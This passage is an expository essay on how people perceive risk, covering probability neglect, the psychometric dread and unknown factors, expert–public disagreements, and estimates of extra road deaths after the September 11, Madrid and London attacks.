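If people gave every 1% chance the same weight, the kind of outcome wouldn't matter. In 2001 Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee argued that it matters a great deal, because people respond less to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. They asked students to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of losing $20 or of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. The median answers were:

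| Outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The answers about money are very close to the 1992 formula, which gives about $0.80 and $19, but the answers about shocks are far from it. If avoiding a 99% chance of a shock is worth $10, the formula gives a value of about 42 cents for avoiding a 1% chance, and the students would have paid nearly 17 times that. They behaved as if the possibility of a shock mattered more than its probability, which Sunstein calls probability neglect.

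In 2010 Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov pointed out that it is easy to multiply $20 by 1%, but there is no obvious way to multiply an electric shock by 1%. This difficulty, rather than emotion, may be why people neglect probabilities, in which case they would do so for any outcome without a price, even an unemotional one. In 2014 Thorsten Pachur, Ralph Hertwig and Roland Wolkewitz asked people to choose between drugs with unpleasant side effects, and between gambles that could lose them amounts of money they had rated as equally bad as the side effects. People attended less to the probabilities when choosing between drugs. This fits both explanations, because the side effects were both more emotional and harder to multiply than the money.

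Another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's results has failed to replicate. They had offered 40 students an imaginary choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the students were certain to get what they chose, 30% chose the kiss, but 65% did when they had a 1% chance of getting it. Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 psychology experiments in many countries, put the choice to more than 7,000 people. About half chose the kiss in both conditions, and the small difference between them was in the opposite direction. The project didn't repeat the experiment on shocks, so that result hasn't been refuted, but it is less secure than its fame suggests.

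Sunstein ran a similar study with a more realistic danger. He asked law students at the University of Chicago the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in a million for some students and 1 in 100,000 for others. When the question mentioned only cancer, without describing it, the median payment was $25 for the smaller risk and $100 for the larger. When it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 for both.

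A payment of $100 implies that preventing one case of cancer is worth $10 million if the risk is 1 in 100,000, and $100 million if it is 1 in a million. The students who read the gruesome description still took some account of the odds, paying an average of about $240 for the larger risk and $130 for the smaller one. Even with the plain wording, a tenfold difference in risk only quadrupled the median payment, so the vivid description probably worsened an existing insensitivity to the odds.

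In 1993 Eric Johnson and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for $100,000 of life insurance on a single flight. On average, people offered $14.12 for a policy that covered only terrorism and $12.03 for one that covered death from any cause. The second policy also covers terrorism, so it should be worth more.

The difference of about $2 is small and could be partly chance, but people should have priced the narrow policy far lower. Different people priced each policy, so nobody knowingly chose the worse deal. "Any cause" may bring little to mind, like "all other problems" in the diagram of the car. Both prices were far too high for the danger. Paying $12 for $100,000 of cover breaks even only if the flight carries a risk of 120 micromorts, many times the real figure for a commercial flight.

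### Learning the odds from experience

In all these experiments, people read a description of the danger. When they learn the odds by trying something repeatedly, they often give rare events too little weight rather than too much. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron and colleagues showed this with 100 Israeli students. Half of them read the odds of each gamble. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could press each one for free, as often as they liked, to see what it paid before making one choice that counted.

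In one problem, the students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons.

The main reason is that many students pressed the buttons too few times to see the rare loss. The typical student made about 15 presses in total, or seven or eight for each button. The loss had a 10% chance of occurring on each press, so the chance of not seeing it in seven presses is 0.9^7, or about 48%. Nearly half of the students who stopped there would not have known that the button could lose them 32 points, even if they judged their own experience accurately.

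In 2018 Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Ralph Hertwig combined studies of this kind, covering more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. They confirmed the gap between description and experience, and found that small samples were its largest cause. Some of the gap remained even when people had seen the rare event about as often as expected from its probability. The size of the gap also varied a lot with the type of problem, so underweighting rare events is not a fixed law of learning from experience.

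These findings could explain why the same person can panic at a news report and be careless about a familiar hazard. Fox's estimate of 170 micromorts a year for driving implies that more than 99% of people who drive for 40 years won't die in a crash, so almost every driver learns from thousands of trips that nothing terrible happens. As Slovic and colleagues observed, even people who drive too fast and too close to the car in front usually arrive safely, and they learn from the news that accidents happen to others. The same driver may know about shark attacks only from reports, which describe the swimmer who was bitten and not the millions who weren't. Speeding then feels safe and swimming feels dangerous, though neither feeling is based on a fair sample.

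In 2008 Greg Barron, Stephen Leider and Jennifer Stack found that people who received a warning after a run of safe experience took more risks than people who had it from the start, even though both groups ended up with the same information. A warning about a new danger may therefore alarm people far more than an equally accurate warning about something they do every day. This is an extrapolation from games with small sums of money, and in real life people usually learn from a mix of warnings and experience.

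### Whether better numbers help

Telling people about bias in general did little to improve their estimates in the 1978 survey of causes of death. Giving them the relevant numbers works much better. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested this with a real BBC News website story about a link between eating mushrooms and a lower risk of mild cognitive impairment. Some readers saw the relative risk, that eating more than two portions a week lowered the chances by 50%. Others saw the absolute risks, about 9 in 100 for people who ate that much and 19 in 100 for those who ate less than one portion. At the end, 1,093 readers completed a survey.

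Readers of the relative version had to guess the absolute risks. Their median guesses of 9 and 17 in 100 were close to the true figures, but only because individual errors cancelled out, and 97% of these readers were wrong. Their typical error for the higher risk was 11 percentage points. The typical error among readers of the absolute version was zero, though they only had to remember a number they had just seen. Readers also found the absolute version just as interesting and easy to understand as the relative one, which is the more useful finding for editors.

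Nobody knows whether the medians would be as good for a much rarer danger. Farmer and colleagues doubt it, and relative risks can mislead most when a danger is rare. For example, a newspaper could accurately report either that deaths from unprovoked shark bites more than doubled in 2025 or that there were five more worldwide than the year before.

The BBC study didn't measure whether readers felt less worried or ate more mushrooms, but Farmer and colleagues cite older trials in which the format changed people's decisions. In one that used imaginary scenarios, 57% of patients chose a medicine when they read its benefit as a relative risk, compared with 15% when they read it as an absolute one. In another, 94% of doctors thought a drug was effective when they saw the relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% who saw the absolute reduction. The format can therefore change choices as well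 as estimates, at least in hypothetical scenarios.

Skill with probabilities may not make people less worried. Perrin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, gave 200 American students news stories about correlations, such as one between watching television and dementia. The students' skill with probabilities had practically no correlation (0.01) with how concerned they thought people should be. Students who mistook the correlations for proof of cause tended to think people should be more concerned (a correlation of 0.29), so understanding the evidence may matter more than being good at arithmetic.

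A clearer format can even increase fear. In 2000 Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor asked psychologists and psychiatrists whether they would discharge a patient from a mental hospital. Twenty-one percent refused when an expert put the patient's chance of becoming violent at 20%, but 41% refused when the expert wrote that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would become violent. The probability is the same, but the second wording leads the reader to picture 20 violent people.

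Pictures of frequencies can also help people judge a risk or make them willing to pay more to avoid it. The usual kind is a grid of small figures in which the people harmed are a different colour. In 2009 Mirta Galesic, Rocio Garcia-Retamero and Gerd Gigerenzer found that such grids helped people, including those who were bad with numbers, judge how much a medical treatment reduced a risk. But in 1997 Eric Stone, Frank Yates and Andrew Parker found that people would pay more for safer tyres and toothpaste when stick figures, instead of numerals, showed how many users would be harmed. Stone's later experiments suggest that this happens mainly when the picture leaves out the unharmed people.

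Showing the unaffected people in a grid of figures is practical when a risk is a few in a hundred, but the grid would have to be enormous for the rare dangers that people are most often accused of exaggerating. Even one coloured figure among 1,000 represents 1,000 micromorts, more than 200 times the risk of a skydive.

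## Ratings of dread, and disagreements between experts and the public

In the late 1970s, members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of professional risk assessors ranked it twentieth. The two groups nearly agreed about motor vehicles, which the League members ranked second and the professionals first. The psychologists who collected these ratings wanted to know what, besides the number of deaths, makes people call something risky. Their method, known as the psychometric paradigm, measures how risky people feel a hazard is and looks for the qualities of hazards that correlate with those ratings.

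### From nine scales to two factors

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published the first of these studies, of 76 League members and their spouses, in 1978. Those who judged risk gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so a rating of 20 meant twice as risky. Nuclear power averaged 250, motor vehicles 247 and X-rays 45. All the participants then rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales.

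Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, put the same items and scales to a more varied group of Americans in 2013. Their averages show what the scales cover and how differently people see three of the technologies:

| Meaning of a 7 | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| People take the risk involuntarily | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Harm comes later | 4.4 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
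| Those exposed don't know the risk | 3.6 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Science doesn't know the risk | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Skill or care can prevent harm | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| The risk is old and familiar | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| It kills many people at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| People dread it | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| A mishap is certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.7 |

Many of these scales are correlated. For example, people tended to dread hazards that seemed likely to kill many people at once (a correlation of 0.68). Factor analysis uses these correlations to replace the nine scales with a smaller number of factors. The researcher averages each scale over all participants, which gives a table of 30 hazards by nine scales, and calculates how strongly each pair of scales correlates across the hazards. The first factor is the weighted sum of the scales that captures as much of the variation as possible. The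 second captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, without being correlated with the first.

The correlation between a scale and a factor is called a loading. In the 2013 data, the dread scale had a loading of −0.20 on the first factor and 0.90 on the second. Squaring these and adding them gives 0.85, so the two factors together account for 85% of the variation in dread. They account for 84% of the variation across all nine scales. Researchers choose names for the factors by looking at the loadings. The first factor is usually called "unknown risk", because it correlates with delayed harm, newness and lack of knowledge. The second is usually called "dread risk", because it correlates with dread, catastrophe, lack of control and death.

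The division was less clear in 1978, when dread had a slightly higher loading on the first factor (0.67) than on the second (0.60), and Fischhoff and colleagues called the factors "technological risk" and "severity". The familiar version comes from later work, mainly Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk*, which mapped 81 hazards using 18 scales. Nuclear reactor accidents were near the extreme for dread and seemed poorly understood. X-rays seemed somewhat unknown but aroused little dread, while car accidents were well known and only moderately dreaded. Slovic reported that the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it, while the unknown factor mattered much less.

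### What later studies found

Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the order of the 30 hazards by perceived risk had changed little in 35 years (a correlation of 0.83), although their study had only 75 usable participants, 33 of whom judged risk. Handguns ranked first, nuclear power second, motor vehicles sixth and X-rays joint 23rd. The two factors also looked much the same, except that nuclear power no longer stood out as unknown, ranking only tenth on that factor.

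Other results did not replicate. In 1978, people wanted larger safety improvements for activities they thought riskier, and tolerated somewhat more risk from more beneficial ones. Neither pattern appeared in 2013, but some of the 2013 answers are hard to believe. On average, people were content with the risk from handguns, which they had rated the riskiest item, and wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber had found in a pilot that people struggled with this task.

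In the 2013 data, hazards that scored higher on the unknown factor seemed less risky to people. This association was about as strong as the one between dread and higher perceived risk. The result also contradicts the popular summary that people fear whatever is unknown, but it is less surprising given that the list included handguns, smoking and fire fighting, which are all dangerous and well understood.

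Gilad Feldman and a colleague planned a much larger replication as a registered report, in which reviewers approve a study's methods before the researchers collect data. They would recruit about 1,000 people and use 14 of the original hazards plus four related to the pandemic. They argued in *Reply to decision letter reviews* that comparing averages for so few hazards could reveal only very strong relationships, so they would have a third of the participants rate both risks and benefits and analyse each person's answers. Chambers (2022) accepted the plan in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*. This acceptance endorses the method but doesn't show whether the original findings hold.

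In a separate replication, *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) asked 382 people to rate the risks and benefits of 24 activities, nine of them chosen to reflect newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. The two factors appeared again when they averaged the ratings, but individuals' ratings supported the factors only modestly.

They also found that individuals who thought an activity was riskier thought it was much less beneficial, although the averages in 1978 and 2013 had shown almost no such relationship. Both results can be true because averaging can hide disagreements between people. If a supporter of nuclear power rates it safe and useful and an opponent rates it dangerous and useless, their average is middling on both scales.

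### What averages hide

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued that averaging ratings across people had made the psychometric paradigm look far more successful than it was. In his data, the usual scales explained only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' risk ratings. By contrast, the two factors explained 60% of the variation in Fox-Glassman and Weber's average ratings.

A simple model shows how large the effect of averaging can be. Let each hazard have a typical level that affects ratings of both dread and risk, and let each person's ratings deviate from it at random. If the deviations are unrelated and vary as much as the hazards do, the correlation between dread and risk, after averaging over n people, is

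r = 1 ÷ (1 + 1/n)

For one person, the correlation between dread and risk ratings is 0.5, so dread explains 25% of the variation in the risk ratings. Averaging the ratings of 75 people raises the correlation to about 0.99, and dread then explains 97% of the variation, because individual differences cancel out. Each person's ratings are still no more predictable than before.

Defenders of the method reply that it was meant to explain differences between hazards. If we want to know why nuclear power alarms a country more than X-rays do, it is sensible to average out the differences between individuals. This is a good reply, but it means the results don't explain why one person is alarmed and a neighbour isn't.

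Sjöberg also objected that dread may be a second measure of felt risk rather than a cause of it, because saying that one dreads something is close to saying that it feels risky. This objection applies to averages too. Researchers could learn more by varying how controllable or catastrophic a hazard is and seeing whether people's ratings change.

The order of the questions can also strengthen the apparent link. In an experiment with 1,352 people, Meier and Song (*Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, 2025) found that ratings of overall risk moved toward people's answers about specific aspects of a hazard when they answered the specific questions first. Fox-Glassman and Weber avoided this problem by asking about overall risk before the nine scales.

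### Mistakes about deaths

The simplest explanation for the gap between experts and the public is that the public has the facts wrong. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared 40 League members, 30 students, 25 members of a business and professional club, and 15 experts in risk assessment. These are the ranks they gave to three of the 30 items, with 1 as the riskiest:

| Item | League members | Students | Club members | Experts |
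|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' ratings correlated at 0.92 with estimated annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the other groups. *Rating the Risks*, which reported the comparison, concluded that the experts treated risk as another word for annual deaths.

The League members and students gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year of all 30 items, so a belief that it killed many people every year does not explain their fear of it. They differed from the experts about what could happen in a bad year. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 nuclear deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated about 3,300 early deaths in its worst-case accident, with many more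 from cancer over the following decades.

Some of these answers were probably far too high. But death records could not have settled the disagreement at the time, because it was about an accident that hadn't happened. Correcting people's estimates of deaths in an average year would not have reassured them.

Experts and non-experts can also disagree about how likely a harm is. Baron, Hershey and Kunreuther, in *Determinants of priority for risk reduction*, surveyed 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis and 150 non-experts. The experts gave lower probabilities, and people who gave lower probabilities worried less and wanted less action. This supports the view that beliefs about likelihood matter, though it doesn't show whose probabilities were right.

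### Whether experts are biased too

The famous comparison of experts with the public included only 15 experts. In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine such studies and found little good evidence that experts judged risks more accurately. In many of the studies, the experts also differed from the public in age, sex or education, so expertise may not explain why their answers differed. Experts who already know the number of road deaths will also rate the risk of driving accurately, but that doesn't show how well they would judge a danger with no statistics.

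Experts can estimate poorly when they have no record to consult. In a 1970s test, seven prominent geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before the clay beneath it gave way. Each gave a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the actual height. None of the ranges did, although three or four should have if the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly.

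Experts' views also vary with where they work. In the early 1990s, Nancy Kraus, Torbjörn Malmfors and Slovic found that toxicologists in industry saw less risk from chemicals than those in universities and government did. Their employers may have influenced them, or people who already thought chemicals were safe may have been more willing to work in industry. Either way, an expert panel's conclusion could depend on who chose its members.

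Experts' estimates can still be better than other people's. Toxicologists, for example, know far more about doses and their effects than most people do. But a disagreement between experts and the public isn't enough to show that the public is mistaken, especially about rare disasters or new chemicals.

### Fairness and responsibility

Slovic thought that the public judged risks by consent, fairness and the chance of catastrophe as well as by deaths. If so, people could know which hazards kill the most and still want the government to give priority to others.

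Friedman (2019), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, surveyed 3,000 Americans about 100 risks, including all 69 that had killed at least 1,000 Americans in 2015. Participants saw two risks at a time. Depending on the question, they chose the one that had killed more people, was more unfair to its victims, was more the government's responsibility to reduce, or deserved more federal money. A risk's score was the proportion of its comparisons in which participants chose it.

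People chose the deadlier risk 72% of the time, almost the same as the students in the 1978 survey of causes of death. The correlation between judged and actual deaths was 0.82, and accuracy hardly varied with education or political party. The supplement to *Priorities for Preventive Action* gives these ranks among the 100 risks:

| Risk | Actual deaths | Judged deaths | Unfairness | Government responsibility | Spending priority |
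|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1 | 3 | 17 | 36 | 2 |
| Air pollution | 6 | 63 | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| Car accidents | 27 | 5 | 25 | 40 | 48 |
| Terrorism | 73 | 51 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Nuclear meltdowns | joint 83 | 94 | 29 | 9 | 49 |

People gave terrorism a high priority even though they ranked it about level with tornadoes and bicycle accidents for the number of Americans killed. They did not want to spend much more on preventing meltdowns than on preventing car accidents. Across all 100 risks, people's judgments of harm alone explained about a third of the variation in their spending priorities, while their judgments of harm, unfairness and government responsibility together explained 83%.

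Friedman also estimated how much each judgment contributed when he considered them together. One percentage point on the unfairness score went with 0.41 points of spending priority. The figures were 0.34 for responsibility, 0.18 for whether the risk would get worse in the future, and 0.11 for harm. Terrorism scored 24 points higher than car accidents on unfairness, 31 higher on responsibility and 24 higher on getting worse, but 34 lower on harm. The difference in priority should therefore be about

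0.41 × 24 + 0.34 × 31 + 0.18 × 24 − 0.11 × 34 ≈ 21 points

The actual difference was 26 points, so these four judgments account for most of it.

This is good evidence against the idea that people want to spend money on fighting terrorism because they have misjudged the number of its victims. It is weaker evidence that their views about fairness cause their priorities, since, as Friedman acknowledges, people may call a risk unfair to justify a policy they favour for other reasons. People did distinguish responsibility from priority, though. They ranked nuclear war first for government responsibility and 21st for spending.

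Fairness may also overlap with the qualities in the psychometric studies. In a follow-up survey, people who called a risk unfair tended to explain that its victims couldn't control their exposure, were harmed deliberately, or suffered extreme pain. Worry did not detectably improve the predictions once Friedman had included the other judgments, whereas Baron and colleagues had found that it largely explained people's desire for action. The results may differ partly because Baron and colleagues didn't have the same measures of fairness and responsibility to compare with worry.

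People's rankings can be accurate overall and still contain systematic errors. People ranked gang violence 14th for deaths when it was 51st, and they ranked homicide, child abuse, killings by police and terrorism each about 20 to 25 places too high. This looks like the effect of drama that Pachur mostly failed to find. However, people also ranked car accidents and drunk driving more than 20 places too high, and several diseases, including Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, about 20 places too low. They may simply notice sudden deaths from outside causes more than deaths from illness in old age. The largest error in the table is for air pollution, which people thought killed far fewer people than it does but still ranked sixth for spending.

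### Cultural values

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people choose which dangers to fear partly to defend the kind of society they prefer. People who distrust big business and value equality tend to emphasise pollution and nuclear accidents, since industry can be blamed for them, while people who value free markets tend to downplay them. On this view, experts have cultural commitments too, and more information won't necessarily resolve the disagreement.

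The legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues tested the last of these claims with about 1,850 Americans in a 2009 study. They asked about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, which most participants knew little about. Among participants given no further information, people with opposing values held similar views of its risks and benefits. Among those who read a balanced account of the risks and benefits, people who favoured markets and traditional authority became more positive, while people who favoured equality became more negative. The researchers chose at random who read the account, so differences in prior knowledge can't easily explain the split.

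Values seem to explain much less when researchers consider many hazards at once. Sjöberg found that answers to questionnaires based on Douglas and Wildavsky's theory accounted for only about 5 to 10% of the variation in people's risk ratings. Because the theory is about why people disagree, it also can't easily explain why most people dread nuclear accidents more than X-rays.

Friedman's survey offers a rough test of whether people adjust their beliefs about danger to fit their cultural values, using political party as a stand-in for those values. If they did, Republicans and Democrats should have made different mistakes about deaths, but they were about equally accurate overall. Their rankings of spending priorities differed by an average of 12 places out of 100, and by much more on a few disputed issues such as climate change, which Democrats ranked sixth and Republicans 69th. Both parties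 gave similar weight to harm, fairness and responsibility, so they differed mainly in how they judged particular risks.

Some differences that look cultural may instead reflect how exposed people are to a risk. White participants ranked lethal force by police 58th for spending, while other participants ranked it sixth and thought it much more unfair. Police kill Black Americans at more than twice the rate for white Americans, so part of this gap could exist even if everyone had the same values.

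## What people did after terrorist attacks and natural disasters

People can say in a survey that they dread a hazard without giving anything up. But after a terrorist attack or a flood, some people change how they travel or what they insure, and official records show the change. Researchers treat these events as natural experiments, since a sudden shift straight after an attack is probably related to it. There is no control group, so to work out how many people died because of the change, researchers have to estimate how many would have died without it.

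### The risks of flying and driving

The economist Ian Savage compared American death rates by mode of travel for 2000 to 2009. He found 7.3 deaths per billion passenger miles in cars and light trucks and 0.07 on commercial flights, according to *Transportation safety over time* from The Journalist's Resource. A 1,000-mile journey therefore carried a risk of about 7.3 micromorts by car and 0.07 by air.

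Savage left out terrorism, so his figures wouldn't have reassured someone afraid of hijackers. *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (American Scientist, 2003), by Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan, included it. They counted 433 passenger deaths on ten major American airlines from 1992 to 2001, including 232 on the four hijacked planes. This works out at 0.079 micromorts per nonstop flight. They calculated the risk per flight because 95% of airline deaths worldwide happened around takeoff or landing, so a long flight is hardly more dangerous than a short one.

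On rural interstate highways, the safest roads, 4.4 drivers died per billion kilometres. At that rate, driving 18 kilometres was as dangerous as taking a nonstop flight of any length. Driving the length of an average flight (1,157 kilometres) was about 65 times as dangerous as flying, even with the hijackings included, which more than doubled the airlines' death rate for the decade.

Nobody knew in October 2001 how many more attacks to expect, so Sivak and Flannagan calculated how often terrorists would have had to repeat the attacks to make flying as dangerous as driving. They found it was about once a month, or about once a year for a driver ten times safer than average. Yearly attacks may not have seemed absurd at the time. But few drivers are that safe, so most people who drove long distances to protect themselves were probably making a mistake, even if they were right to expect more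 attacks.

Flying has remained much safer than driving. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* gives the 2023 death rates as 0.003 per 100 million passenger miles by air and 0.53 in cars and trucks. A single crash can greatly change the airline rate. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, according to Gigafact (2025). Those deaths alone, divided by the 773 billion miles that passengers flew in 2023, would come to about 0.009 per 100 million miles, still only about one-sixtieth of the rate for cars and trucks.

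### Extra road deaths after September 2001

Gigerenzer reasoned that if Americans flew less and drove some of those miles instead, more of them would have died on the roads. Passengers flew 20% fewer miles in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17% fewer in November and 12% fewer in December. Road traffic, which had been growing by 0.9% a year before the attacks, grew by 2.8% in the last three months of 2001. On rural interstates, where people do much of their long-distance driving, growth rose from 1% to 5.2%. Growth returned to normal after about a year.

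He then estimated how many fatal crashes would have happened each month without the attacks. He took the average for each calendar month from 1996 to 2000 and added nine, because the first eight months of 2001 had averaged nine more fatal crashes than the same months in earlier years. From October 2001 to September 2002, there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this estimate. Multiplying by 1.06 deaths per crash gave him 1,595 additional deaths, about six times the number of passengers who died on the four planes.

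The estimate of 1,595 extra deaths is very sensitive to the baseline. About 42,000 people died on American roads in 2001, so the extra deaths are less than 4% of a normal year's total. If the expected number of deaths were 1% higher, the estimate would fall by about 420. Also, 1,188 of the 1,505 extra crashes came in 2002, and the months before the attacks predict that year less reliably than they predict late 2001.

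Other researchers used different baselines and got quite different numbers:

| Estimate | Period | Extra deaths | Basis for the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer's first estimate | October to December 2001 | 353 | Average for the same months, 1996–2000 |
| Sivak and Flannagan | October to December 2001 | 1,018 | Trend from 2000 to 2001 in January to August |
| Blalock and colleagues | October to December 2001 | about 980 | Statistical model with trends, weather and road conditions |
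| Gigerenzer's later estimate | October 2001 to September 2002 | 1,595 | Five-year average plus nine crashes a month |
| Blalock and colleagues | Late 2001 onwards | up to 2,300 | The same statistical model |

The first two rows cover the same three months. Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* describes how Gigerenzer estimated 353 extra road deaths. *Consequences for road traffic fatalities of the reduction in flying* (Sivak and Flannagan, 2004) estimated nearly three times as many. If both estimates started from the same count of actual deaths, their expected totals differed by only 665, or about 6%.

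The model in the table comes from *Driving fatalities after 9/11*, by Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon. Their figures changed between versions of the paper. The version published in 2009 gives 327 extra driving deaths a month in late 2001 and as many as 2,300 in total, while another gives 344 a month and about 2,170 in total. The Cornell Daily Sun (2005) reported their total as 1,200. All the versions point to an increase, but the long-run total depends heavily on how the model separates the effect of the attacks from other changes in later years.

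### How many deaths could switching to cars explain?

If people replaced flights with drives of the same length, then

extra deaths = miles switched × (death rate by road − death rate by air)

American airlines flew roughly 40 billion domestic passenger miles a month at the time, so the declines that Gigerenzer reports add up to about 20 billion fewer passenger miles by the end of 2001. If people had driven all those miles instead, Savage's rates imply about 145 extra deaths. The estimate rises to about 300 if we assume that everybody drove alone and use the death rate for everyone killed on the roads, including pedestrians, which was about 15 per billion vehicle miles.

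This is an upper limit and probably too high, because many people must have cancelled their trips or taken a train. Even so, it is a little below the lowest estimate in the table and less than a third of the 1,018. So if the higher estimates are right, something other than people driving instead of flying caused most of the extra deaths.

According to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004), traffic on rural interstates was 4% above trend in late 2001, but deaths there were only 1% above trend. Local roads accounted for 45% of the extra deaths, and pedestrians and cyclists for more than their usual share. Sivak and Flannagan suggested that some people gave up flying and made ordinary family trips by car instead. Those trips would still result from avoiding planes, but they wouldn't replace the flights mile for mile. Blalock and colleagues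 also found that the increase in driving explained only some of the extra deaths, about 185 of 327 a month.

Stress may explain some of the remaining rise in road deaths after the September 11 attacks. *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* (Ayton, Murray and Hampton, 2019) describes an analysis by Jenny Su and colleagues, who found that road deaths rose significantly only in the Northeast, near the attacks. Citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs also rose only there. Su's group argued that Americans hadn't driven unusually far in late 2001, given that traffic had grown by an average of 2.9% a year since 1970, and that fear had instead made them drive worse.

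Gigerenzer and a colleague replied with a comparison of all 50 states and Washington, D.C. Driving rose by 27 miles per person a month in late 2001, compared with an average rise of 10 miles in the same months of the previous five years. It rose most in states with more highway or more cars per person, and traffic deaths rose more where driving rose more. Distance from New York had little to do with the change in deaths. This is good evidence that extra driving contributed to the deaths, but it doesn't rule out stress as another cause. In their figures, deaths per mile also rose by about 4% nationally and 11% in the Northeast, which more driving alone wouldn't cause.

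Discover's *Terrorism Linked to Traffic Accidents* reports Guy Stecklov and Joshua Goldstein's finding that fatal crashes in Israel increased about three days after terrorist attacks, and increased more after attacks that killed more people. Stress is a plausible explanation here too. Stecklov and Goldstein suspected that people stayed at home at first, then went back on the road before they had recovered.

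Some travellers may have avoided planes because of the security queues. Blalock told the Cornell newspaper that people were "either afraid to fly, or they were discouraged by the security hassles". Schneier, in *Excess Automobile Deaths as a Result of 9/11*, quotes an estimate that airport delays led to 500 or more extra road deaths a year because people drove short trips instead of flying. People who drove to avoid the queues weren't necessarily overestimating the risk of terrorism, although fear of terrorism may have led to the queues.

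The immediate effect is uncertain too. *Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11* (Deonandan and Backwell, 2011) found no appreciable change in the death rate during the 20 days after the attacks, though minor injuries increased. Together, the studies make it likely that several hundred more people than usual died on the roads in late 2001 and that some of them would otherwise have flown. They don't support the common claim that fear of flying killed 1,595 people.

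### Madrid, London and Tokyo

In March 2004, terrorists bombed four commuter trains in Madrid and killed 191 people. *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk* (López-Rousseau, 2005) found that train travel in Spain then fell by 4 to 6% for two months, much as Americans had flown less after the September 11 attacks. Road deaths did not rise, however, and both road traffic and fatal crashes fell.

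López-Rousseau pointed out that Spaniards had lived with terrorism for decades, so one more attack may have frightened them less. Spain also had fewer cars than the United States (586 per 1,000 people, compared with 808) and good public transport. *Estimating behavioral changes for transportation modes after terrorist attacks* (von Winterfeldt and Prager, 2010) reports that passenger numbers on Madrid's metro and buses dropped for only one day.

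But Spain is a weak test of whether avoiding trains costs lives, because people avoided so little train travel. Spaniards travelled roughly 20 billion kilometres a year by train, so a 5% drop for two months comes to about 170 million kilometres. At ten deaths per billion kilometres of driving, there would have been about two more deaths if all of this travel had moved to cars. Nobody could have detected two extra deaths among the several hundred on Spanish roads each month.

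In July 2005, bombs on three underground trains and a bus killed 52 people in London. Ayton and colleagues used trends from other years to predict how many people would have travelled, and how many would have been hurt in traffic accidents, without the attacks. Over the following nine months, passengers made 55.6 million (7.1%) fewer underground journeys than predicted. On the main roads surveyed, there were 10.6% more cyclists than predicted. In the second half of the year, 1,604 cyclists were injured or killed in accidents, 214 more than predicted. Car casualties were slightly lower than predicted.

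Few of the passengers who stopped using the underground can have taken up cycling. About 1.1 million people travelled into central London by underground each day, and only 18,000 by bicycle. If the same percentage changes applied to these travellers, about 78,000 people a day left the underground and 1,900 started cycling. Most of the others must have travelled some other way or stayed at home. Von Winterfeldt and Prager report that the drop was larger at weekends and holidays, when people travel mainly for shopping and leisure and can more easily cancel their trips.

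The 214 casualties were also mostly injuries. At London's usual ratio of deaths to injuries among cyclists, they would include about one death. Another analysis, which von Winterfeldt and Prager summarise, found no increase in accidents. Different baselines may again explain the disagreement. Cyclist casualties had been falling for ten years, so a year with no further fall would count as an increase compared with a forecast that continued the trend, but not compared with the year before.

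In 1995, a religious cult released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway and killed 12 people, but the number of passengers did not drop significantly. Tokyo commuters had few other ways to get to work. The Kobe earthquake had killed more than 6,000 people two months earlier, which may have made the attack seem less important.

These comparisons suggest that fear leads to many deaths only when people have a more dangerous substitute and use it for long distances. An American who avoided flying might drive 700 miles instead. A Londoner who avoided the Underground might cycle a few miles, and a Tokyo commuter often had no practical alternative to the subway. Familiarity with terrorism may matter too, but Londoners had also lived through decades of bombings and still avoided the trains for months.

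### Dropping flood and earthquake insurance

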